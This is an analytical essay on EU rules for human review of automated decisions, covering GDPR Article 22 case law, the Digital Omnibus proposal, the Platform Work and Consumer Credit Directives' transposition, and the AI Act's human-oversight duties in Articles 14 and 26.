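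In response, Germany's federal government proposed a bill in February 2024 to replace section 31 with a new section 37a. The new section would have covered calculating scores as well as using them, addressing one of the Wiesbaden court's doubts. It would have banned the use of certain data for scoring, including sensitive data, addresses, payments in and out of bank accounts, and information from social networks. Companies would have had to tell people which criteria influenced their score most. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in early 2025.

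### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

People cannot make much use of a right to human intervention if they do not know what to object to. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment that she was not creditworthy enough.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

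The comparison with different data is the most useful part of the explanation for a human review. If the housing benefit claimant learns that her fraud score would have been 40 instead of 83 without a record of a second address, she can send proof that she moved out, and the reviewer has something specific to check. An official who sees only the score of 83 has little to consider except the claimant's insistence that it is wrong. But the Court was interpreting the affected person's right, and it did not require companies to give their own reviewers the same explanation.

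### How courts and regulators test a human's part

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, revised in February 2018, gave the first common answer on when a decision is solely automated. They say organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies an automated result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also advise organisations to record how much humans take part and at what stage.

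This is close to the test Bygrave proposed for the 1995 Directive, with more detail about the reviewer. It would probably cover the benefits official, who had the authority to reject the software's recommendation but did not read the documents. It does not explain how an outsider could prove that the official had not read them.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, published in May 2022, found that courts and regulators increasingly examined the whole organisation, including its structure, reporting lines and staff training, before they accepted that a human had taken a meaningful part in a decision. The think tank reviewed more than 70 cases from 18 countries in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Only 19 were court rulings, and the rest were decisions, opinions or guidance from regulators.

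The published cases show that national bodies were developing similar tests without waiting for the Court of Justice. The Future of Privacy Forum also found that these bodies used other parts of the GDPR, such as the duties of fairness and transparency, to protect people whose cases did not meet the threshold of Article 22. The cases cannot show how often nominal review occurs, because most people never learn enough to complain.

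Courts applying similar tests can still reach opposite results, even within one city. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and the drivers sued in Amsterdam. Uber replied that its risk team investigated such flags. Two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver permanently, and a third decided if they disagreed. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

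The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees' part was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not adequately explained what they had done in the drivers' cases or what qualified them to do it. The two rulings differ mostly in the proof they required. The lower court accepted a plausible description of the procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that it had made a difference.

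Who has to prove that a review was meaningful probably matters more than the definition of "solely". Uber held all the records of its reviews, and a driver could hardly prove that two reviewers he didn't know had not thought carefully about his account. Article 22 has far more practical force in a country whose courts make the organisation prove meaningful review than in one whose courts accept an internal protocol.

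Austrian authorities disagreed about software that its users had explicitly described as an aid. The public employment service wanted to use it to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups to guide the support they received. A counsellor would make the final choice. The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. That December, the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, relying on instructions and training meant to stop counsellors from adopting the prediction uncritically.

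Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. The court asked how strongly the prediction would determine what counsellors did, and did not consider instructions and training enough to settle the question. It sent the case back to the lower court for further findings.

The Austrian ruling shows that the reasoning in SCHUFA can apply beyond credit scores. In SCHUFA, one company calculated the score and another used it, and the Court of Justice relied partly on the gap in protection this created. The Austrian employment service both ran the model and made the decisions. If the reasoning also applies when one body does both, it can apply to a benefits office, where a fraud score that officials nearly always follow could itself be a prohibited decision unless a law authorises it.

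There are now two ways to assess the review done by an official who clicked "confirm". One is to check whether the official had the time, knowledge and authority to disagree, and whether they read the file. The other is to measure how closely final decisions follow the software's output. Neither is sufficient alone, because well-trained staff can still approve everything, and careful reviewers of a very accurate system will agree with it nearly every time even though their review is genuine.

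The second test is nevertheless easier for an outsider to apply, provided the office keeps figures. If officials confirmed 1,990 of 2,000 recommended refusals in a median of eight seconds, the office would need to explain how they had assessed the cases. Palmiotto argues that the existing legal categories fit such systems poorly because much software assists human decision-makers rather than replacing them. She proposes adding a taxonomy of systems to help identify which fundamental rights and sectoral laws are at stake. SCHUFA reduced this problem but did not remove it, because someone must still distinguish software that influences a decision from software that determines it.

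Regulators are still developing the first test. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance about meaningful human intervention, which covered staff, technology design, working procedures and governance. The authority treated time pressure as one factor that can make a review meaningless. Such guidance can make a vague EU term usable, but it does not bind authorities in other member states.

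### The proposal to reword Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing Article 22 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The change is part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would allow solely automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to face such decisions.

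The proposal would also change the contract exception so that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a regulator may ask an online lender why an employee could not have assessed the application. Under the proposal, the fact that an employee could have done so would not count against the lender's use of automation.

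The Commission defends the change mainly on grounds of legal certainty, and business groups have welcomed it for the same reason. Almost any automated decision could in theory be made by a person, so a strict reading of "necessary" might leave the contract exception covering little. Having a person assess every small online loan would also be slow and expensive.

Digital rights groups and worker representatives say the proposal would reduce protection. EDRi (2026) objected that it moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, argued that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier.

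The critics have a stronger case on contracts than on the form of the rule. If a decision is lawful "only where" an exception applies, it is still prohibited in all other cases, and this wording is arguably plainer than a "right" that the Court had to interpret as a prohibition. But the contract exception would become noticeably wider, so companies would have less reason to involve a human before the decision, and applicants would depend more on asking for one afterwards. The housing benefit claimant would see little difference, because her case falls under the exception for decisions authorised by law.

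Member states have moved back towards the present text. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of their first compromise dropped the change to Article 22. A later version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, amended the article again but restored the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. It kept the right to human intervention for contracts and consent. Its recital 38 kept the Commission's point that an organisation may automate a contractual decision even if a human could have taken it, and added that the organisation should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods.

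Supporters of reform dislike this kind of compromise. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of what remained of the Commission's GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, which lack the force of the articles. For Article 22, this could produce the uncertainty the Commission wanted to remove. A German court might follow the recital while a French court gives more weight to the word "necessary".

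Another recital in the Council's May text might do more to reduce divergence. Under it, national authorities should keep their guidance consistent with that of the European Data Protection Board and update it where necessary. If the Board described in detail what a meaningful human review requires, national authorities would find it harder to publish weaker tests. The Council also expects later changes to bring the police directive into line with the amended GDPR, so new wording in Article 22 could eventually lead national parliaments to revisit their laws implementing Article 11 of that directive.

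The member states agreed their common position in October 2026, but White noted in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. In its *Ranking* of members of Parliament, the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group.

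## Whether more detailed duties survive transposition better: platform work and consumer credit

The EU has already adopted two directives with more detailed rules on human involvement than Article 22 of the GDPR, where negotiators are still arguing over a few words. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, Bolt and Wolt, and the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers loans to consumers. Both reached their deadlines in late 2026, so they offer an early test of whether national laws diverge less when the EU text is more specific.

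More detailed duties may survive transposition better because omissions are easier to spot. If the EU text sets a two-week deadline and a national law has none, anyone comparing the two can see the gap, whereas a law that copies the words "human intervention" leaves little to check. But a longer list of duties also gives parliaments more to drop and companies more to lobby against.

### What platforms must do

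Suppose a delivery company's software flags a courier in Tallinn for suspected fraud and recommends closing his account, and an employee approves the closure. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the courier would first have to argue that the decision was solely automated, as Uber drivers did in Amsterdam. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes that argument mostly unnecessary, because its duties apply to decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems.

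Article 10 requires the company to oversee these systems. At least every two years, the company must evaluate, with the involvement of workers' representatives, how individual decisions affect the people working for it. It must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to do this work, including the authority to override automated decisions. If the evaluation shows that decisions infringed someone's rights, or shows a high risk of discrimination, the company must act to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

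The company may not dismiss or discipline staff for doing this work. None of the older EU provisions on automated decisions gives reviewers this protection, although an employee who keeps reversing account closures may annoy a manager who wants fraud figures to look good.

Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". Under Article 11, the company must give the courier written reasons for closing his account no later than the day the closure takes effect, and provide a contact person with whom he can discuss them. He can also request a review, and the company must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the closure infringed his rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate him.

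Such reviews could change many outcomes. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, so the error rate in Tallinn could be quite different.

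Under the directive, data protection authorities supervise the oversight clauses on data protection matters and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, such as records of how its employee handled the courier's case.

Even so, the directive's most important words are vague. It does not define what it means for a human being to take a decision, so an employee who clicks "confirm" after eight seconds might satisfy a literal reading. It expressly gives the power to override to the staff who oversee the system, but not to whoever closes the account or handles the courier's request. Article 11 is titled "Human review", but its text only requires the platform to review the decision, not to assign the review to a different employee. A parliament could copy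 these provisions faithfully and reproduce the same gaps in national law.

One of the precise rules is also hard to apply. The company must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it, but it has two weeks from receiving a review request to reply. If the company closes the account on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March. National drafters must either copy this mismatch or work around it, and they may well do so in different ways.

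The review right also excludes "business users" as defined in an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, meaning people who sell goods or services to consumers through such platforms in a professional capacity. Whether a self-employed driver is one may be disputed. This exclusion does not apply to the rule that a human must decide on account closures.

### What lenders must do

The consumer credit rule is shorter. Article 18(8), which the legal website Lawplayer reproduces, gives consumers a right to human intervention from the creditor when a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This consists of the right to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, to express a point of view, and to request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

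This would have helped OQ, the woman whose loan application led to the SCHUFA judgment. She would not have needed to show that the bank "draws strongly" on her score, because the word "involves" covers a score that merely contributes to the assessment. She would also have sent her request directly to the bank, which can grant the loan. The bank would still have needed SCHUFA's help to explain the score.

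The article is more exact about "human intervention" than the GDPR because it lists what the consumer may ask for. But it sets no deadline for the review and does not specify the reviewer's training or independence. A bank employee could listen to OQ, look at the same score and refuse the loan again.

An EU document on the revision of the previous credit directive, from 2008, had already linked legal uncertainty to the "imprecise wording of some provisions". The document, available from the Austrian Parliament, was criticising the directive in general, not a rule on human review.

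The two directives also leave national parliaments different amounts of freedom. The Platform Work Directive sets minimum standards, so states may adopt rules more favourable to platform workers. Article 28 also lets them make the oversight clauses more specific by law or collective agreement. The Consumer Credit Directive generally prohibits national rules that diverge from its harmonised provisions. If national credit laws turn out to be more alike than platform work laws, this difference might explain it better than the wording of the oversight clauses.

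### How the clauses compare with the police rule

Article 11 of the LED, whose right to human intervention some parliaments left out, is a useful baseline.

| Element | Article 11 LED | Platform Work Directive | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with serious effects, if a law authorises them | Decisions "taken or supported" by automated systems | Credit assessments that involve automated processing |
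| Who acts | Someone at the controller | A human for account closures; trained oversight staff; a contact person; the platform for reviews | The creditor |
| When | On request; no deadline | Before an account closure takes effect; within two weeks of a review request; an evaluation at least every two years | On request; no deadline |
| With what powers | Not specified | Oversight staff can override decisions and have protection from dismissal | Review of the assessment and the lending decision; reviewer's own powers not specified |
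| With what proof | None in the article | Written reasons, a written reply to review requests, and evaluations that go to workers' representatives | An explanation to the consumer; no record of the review in the clause |

The biggest difference is in the first row. A police force can try to avoid the LED's safeguard by giving an officer a nominal part in the decision, but companies have much less to gain from doing the same under the newer directives.

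The other major change is that platforms must document the review in a written reply. The courier can show this reply to a union or a judge, although it does not prove that anyone thought carefully about his case. A labour inspector can also see if 500 couriers received the same paragraph. The credit rule is closer to the LED here, as neither clause requires the organisation to document the review.

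### How far transposition had got

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia transposed the Platform Work Directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver count reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). That count may be too high, because the directive required national laws to be in force by the deadline, and Lithuania's parliament voted on 1 December on changes that apply from January (15min's *Nuo sausio*).

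About ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark. On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

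The more detailed text was not quicker to transpose. Two thirds of member states missed the LED's deadline in 2018, and 23 of 27 (85%) missed the Platform Work Directive's. But the oversight clauses were probably not the main obstacle. The directive also requires states to presume that people are employees when a platform directs and controls their work, which affects wages, sick pay and social insurance. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) describes a German debate that is mostly about subcontractors and direct employment. Finland published a draft law in July after a working group of government, employers and unions failed to agree (Valtioneuvosto's *Luonnos uudesta alustatyölaista lausuntokierrokselle* (2026)).

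Member states had to adopt their consumer credit laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Two weeks of application is too short for complaints or judgments to show how lenders handle requests for human review. The comparison of national laws below covers only platform work, so it doesn't show how well parliaments transposed the credit rule.

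### What national drafters did with the oversight clauses

The explanatory memorandum to Estonia's platform work bill, by Mäevere, Rahumets and colleagues (2026), *Platvormitöö seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, lists a duty of human oversight, a right to an explanation and a right to request a review. Lithuania's new law requires platforms to ensure proper human oversight of automated decisions, according to a parliamentary press release in ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*. The legal portal epravo.cz explains that the Czech draft regulates automated decisions that significantly affect platform workers. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expects most of the draft to take effect in January 2027.

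These are summaries, which tend to leave out the details that matter most for this test. A promise of proper human oversight in a press release does not show whether the statute also contains the two-week deadline, the power to override and the protection from dismissal. The general duty therefore appears to have survived in all three countries, but it is unclear whether the details did.

Estonia may have weakened the directive's requirement that a human being take the decision to close an account. Mäevere and colleagues describe the aim as ensuring that such decisions are not made "solely" automatically, and refer elsewhere to a ban on fully automated decisions that seriously harm the worker. This is the old test from 1995. An employee's eight-second click might be enough to show that a decision was not fully automated, even if it would be hard to say that the employee took it. The memorandum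 is not the statute, and Estonian courts should read the act in line with the directive, but a company's lawyer could still quote the memorandum.

The Estonian trade union confederation EAKL (2026) found that a draft of the Estonian act omitted one of the directive's rules, though not one from the oversight clauses. The directive requires platforms to give workers a private channel for talking to each other and bans platforms from monitoring it. The draft provided for the channel, but only the explanatory memorandum contained the ban, and EAKL objected that a memorandum cannot replace a legal rule. EAKL commented in March 2026, months before parliament passed the act, so its comments do not show whether the final text omits the ban.

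The drafters left out the ban even though it was clear. But because the wording was specific, EAKL could point to the missing sentence and propose adding it. A draft that copied a vague phrase in full would have been harder to object to.

The Czech draft may go further than the directive. Svaz energetiky, an energy industry association, complained that the draft would impose duties on any employer whose software has automated elements, such as a shift planner, not just on platforms. Employers have an interest in making a bill sound burdensome, and the government's explanatory memorandum, published by the small-business association AMSP, describes a bill focused on platform work. The complaint is plausible, though, because the bill also amends the general Labour Code. Germany's government has no current plans to extend the rules beyond platform work. If both countries keep to these positions,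 a warehouse worker whose employer uses software to set shifts could have protection in the Czech Republic but not in Germany, and both laws could comply with the directive.

In Lithuania, the chair of parliament's human rights committee said the country was going slightly beyond the minimum. The press release does not specify how. Another senior member of parliament conceded that the package might not have fulfilled all of its original plans.

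National drafters also had to choose where to put the rules. Estonia's government considered amending existing laws on employment, workplace safety, data protection and labour disputes, but decided on a separate act because scattered rules would be hard to understand. It also pointed out that employment law does not cover self-employed couriers, although the directive gives them most of its rights. A separate act reduces the risk of relocation. Lithuania instead amended its Labour Code and related laws, so a self-employed courier there may have to consult more than one law.

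Estonia's memorandum also shows how a law can narrow a right through a definition. Anyone other than a union or an elected workers' representative needs written authorisation from at least five platform workers to represent them. The directive leaves such arrangements largely to national law. The courier in Tallinn can still request a review himself, but an adviser acting only for him might not count as his representative under the act.

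None of this guarantees a change in practice. While the Estonian bill was pending, Bolt and Wolt expected no major changes to how they operate, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026). They may already have had people reviewing account closures. Or they may have been thinking mainly of employment status, or expected the new duties to be easy to meet on paper.

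### What else could explain the results

Three national laws, known mainly from summaries, are not enough evidence that specific wording reduces divergence. Even if every state eventually adopts the oversight clauses in full, the wording might not be the reason.

Trade unions are an obvious alternative explanation. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) published a guide in March to help its members influence the national laws, and accused platforms of trying to "dilute, delay or distort" the directive. Football fans with stadium bans had no comparable organisation reading the drafts of police laws in 2018. Pressure from unions and companies could also make national laws diverge, depending on which side has more influence. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken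 existing labour law, although the directive does not allow states to use it as grounds for reducing general protection.

According to EUobserver, Spain's Rider Law of 2021 already contained rules on algorithmic transparency, so strong Spanish rules in 2027 might come mostly from earlier national law rather than the directive. Spain still missed the transposition deadline, which suggests that having relevant law does not ensure that a state transposes on time. The Rider Law also shows that enforcement can be difficult, since Glovo, the largest delivery company, continued to hire riders as self-employed after it passed. In consumer credit, Poland's banking rules of 2019 are a similar case of earlier national law.

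General data protection law can also have effects that look like those of the new directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated driver suspensions. The Netherlands had only published a draft bill to transpose the directive that June (Global Workplace Insider's *EU Platform Work Directive*), so the fine must have rested on older rules. If Dutch platforms now take human review more seriously, the fine is at least as likely to be the cause as the wording of a future statute.

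The sectors also differ. A delivery app can record when an employee opened a courier's file and what the employee changed, and couriers can compare their experiences. Loan applicants rarely know each other, and police forces can keep much of their work secret, so a duty that works for couriers might fail in policing even if the wording is identical.

A better test would compare duties within the same directive, since the same parliaments, unions and companies are involved. The directive sets an exact two-week deadline for replies but doesn't say how many reviewers count as "sufficient human resources". If most statutes keep the deadline but define sufficient staffing differently or not at all, that would be fairly strong evidence that exact wording survives better. If they alter both equally often, the case for more detailed drafting would look weak. Most of the laws needed for this comparison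 do not exist yet, and the Commission's review of the directive is not due until December 2029.

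## What the AI Act requires of human oversight and where it leaves national choice

The AI Act covers much of the same software as the platform work and consumer credit directives, including systems that help decide whether to close a courier's account or lend someone money. But it is a regulation, so its oversight rules apply in the same words in all 27 member states, and parliaments do not have to write them into national law. The rules leave many decisions to the companies and public bodies that must follow them, and national law can change the result at several points.

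### Which systems are high-risk

The Act's main oversight rules, Articles 14 and 26, apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 6(1) classes AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Article 6(2) adds the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

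The housing benefit software from the earlier example is in Annex III because a public authority uses it to judge eligibility. Annex III's exception for systems that detect financial fraud is part of the entry on credit scoring, so, as worded, a benefits office could not use it to take a fraud-risk score off the list.

The software must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system does this. Finland's automated decisions follow rules that people drew up in advance, so they may fall outside the Act, although Article 22 GDPR can still apply to them.

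Article 6(3) lets the provider, usually the developer, treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself but must document it and register the system. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces these rules, can challenge the assessment. Systems that profile people, as the fraud-risk software does, never qualify for the exception.

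Under the draft guidelines, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision. However, the law firm Freshfields notes that the degree of human involvement can support a provider's argument that its system does only limited or preparatory work. Article 22 GDPR, by contrast, does not apply when an official plays a real part in the decision.

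General-purpose AI can also be high-risk. According to the draft, if a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot's intended purpose includes them. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Under Article 25, a benefits office that turned an ordinary chatbot into a tool for judging claims would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

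The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of those who use them, which will matter more for human oversight.

### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. Its recitals warn of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states if standards and guidance are not ready in time. The dates below come from the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

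| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems can also cover units supplied years later, because recital 39 of the amendment bases it on when the provider sold or supplied the first unit of a given type and model. A bank could therefore license a credit-scoring system in 2031 that its developer first sold in November 2027, and neither company would have these duties as long as the design stayed the same. The Act does not define a significant change of design, so people will probably argue about whether retraining a model counts as one.

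Public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030. If the benefits office's software is in use before December 2027 and its design does not change much, the official could keep confirming each refusal after eight seconds until that deadline without breaching Article 14 or 26.

Under the amendment, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products with equivalent safety law, the Commission can now limit the requirements of Article 14 but not those of Article 26.

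### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including through suitable interface tools. This duty falls on the provider and concerns what the system allows people to do. Software with a clear display and a working override button could comply even if its users never overrode it.

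Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

The same paragraph covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse resulting from predictable human behaviour. This may be the best argument in the Act against nominal review. If the instructions tell officials to read the file before confirming a refusal, an official who confirms after eight seconds is using the system outside its intended conditions, and such behaviour is predictable in a busy office. A provider that had done nothing to discourage it would be in a weak position. But the Act does not state this explicitly, and the courts cannot settle it until the duties apply.

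Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both. For the benefits software, a built-in measure might hide the score until the official has opened the claimant's documents. An instruction to the deployer might require a second official to recheck every twentieth refusal. The provider chooses which approach to use, and writing an instruction is usually cheaper than redesigning a screen.

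Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Point | Ability | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for faults | Knowing that the score is unreliable for people who have just moved |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Knowing that a score of 83 makes refusal look right before anyone reads the file |
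| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether 83 means an 83% chance of fraud or only a high rank among claims |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Granting the benefit despite the recommendation |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Halting a batch of refusals after spotting an error |

The provider must meet all five only "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (b) is unusual because it makes a psychological problem part of a product requirement, but it requires only awareness, and an official can understand automation bias and still click "confirm". It would also be hard to prove that bias caused a particular refusal, since there is often no agreed correct decision to compare it with.

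Point (d) gives overseers the technical means to override a system, but it does not protect an official whose manager dislikes overrides. The Platform Work Directive does protect the staff who oversee platforms' systems.

Paragraph 5 is much more exact. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, but not to checking that someone is who they claim to be. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log who did the checking. The word "separately" leaves some doubt about whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

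The two-person check has a broad exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The police cameras in the earlier stadium example would probably be unlawful however many officers checked the matches. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited police from using live face-matching in public places unless it is strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as finding an abduction victim or a suspect in a serious crime. If the police searched recorded footage for a suspect, the two-person check would normally apply, and Article 26(10) would bar any decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of the system. Where national law removes the two-person check, the remaining protection is the ban on decisions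 based "solely" on the output, a term that dates from 1995, and one officer's quick look might be enough to satisfy it.

### What deployers must do

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission's *Article 26*). The benefits office would have to choose an official who understands the system and the law on housing benefit, train that official, and let them grant a claim even when the software advises refusing it.

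Of these words, "support" could offer the most protection against eight-second reviews, because it could include enough time to read the file. But Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. An office with a target of 60 files an hour could argue that this freedom covers the target. A court might well find that an official with one minute per file lacks the necessary support, but the text does not guarantee that outcome.

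The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now "support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter wording of Article 26(2) has not changed, so people who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary training, but Article 4 is now less useful for working out how much training that is.

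Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, and this duty binds the benefits office to the provider's oversight measures. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. No provision expressly requires the logs of benefits software to show how long an official had a file open.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight, and they must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The authority could then compare the planned oversight with what officials actually do.

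### Who fills in the undefined terms

Article 3 defines about 70 terms, including "deep fake" and "floating-point operation", but not human oversight or any of the terms below.

| Term | Where | Who must first decide what it means |
|---|---|---|
| "effectively overseen" | Article 14(1) | The provider, when designing the system |
| "commensurate with the risks" | Article 14(3) | The provider, when choosing oversight measures |
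| "as appropriate and proportionate" | Article 14(4) | The provider, for each of the five abilities |
| "separately verified" | Article 14(5) | The provider in its instructions, then the deployer |
| "disproportionate" | Article 14(5) | EU or national legislators |
| "necessary competence, training and authority" | Articles 14(5) and 26(2) | The deployer, when assigning staff |
| "necessary support" | Article 26(2) | The deployer, when setting workloads and procedures |

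Standards and Commission guidelines should narrow these choices, authorities can reject the choices made, and the Court of Justice has the final say. Until then, the parties that would pay for more demanding oversight mostly decide how much of it is necessary. A public authority that develops its own software is both provider and deployer, so it makes both sets of decisions.

It makes sense to start with the provider and the deployer, because the provider knows best what its system can do and where it fails, and the deployer knows its own staff and cases. But two benefits offices could buy the same software and define a competent reviewer quite differently, so a common text can acquire several meanings even without national legislation.

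### How Article 14 differs from Article 22 GDPR

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the systems behind decisions rather than the decisions themselves, which Article 22 GDPR regulates. Article 14 alone would not stop the benefits office from letting its software send out refusals without officials. The software would have to be capable of effective oversight, and Article 26 would require someone competent to oversee it, but that person could just watch 2,000 refusals appear on a dashboard. Neither article gives the claimant a right to demand a human decision. She would have to rely on the GDPR for that, which the AI Act leaves intact.

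If an official confirms each refusal, the AI Act may be more useful to the person refused. The office can argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply because a person decided, but it cannot use that argument to avoid Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Article 14's clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that make recommendations for decisions people take.

The claimant also has rights under the AI Act. Article 26(11) requires the office to tell her that it uses a high-risk system, even if the system only assists the official. Article 86 lets her ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can also complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, which must take her complaint into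 account in its surveillance work, but the Act does not entitle her to a ruling on her case.

According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the right to an explanation in Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because it applies only to high-risk systems and "lingers in the shadow" of the equivalent GDPR right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. But the GDPR's rules on explaining automated decisions mostly cover decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should be most useful when an official has formally made the decision.

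Whether all this makes Article 14 stronger or weaker than Article 22 depends largely on how well product safety law suits the problem. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) describes the Act as structured on Europe's product safety regime. Under that kind of law, the seller of a lift has to make it safe before anyone uses it, and passengers do not have to assert a right to a safe lift.

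The best argument for calling Article 14 stronger is that it applies without a complaint. Many people never learn that software affected a decision about them, so Article 14 can protect people whom Article 22 misses. It also covers software that assists officials, which Palmiotto considers a poor fit for the existing legal categories. And it can change what an official sees on screen before the first refusal goes out, whereas court review under Article 22 comes years later.

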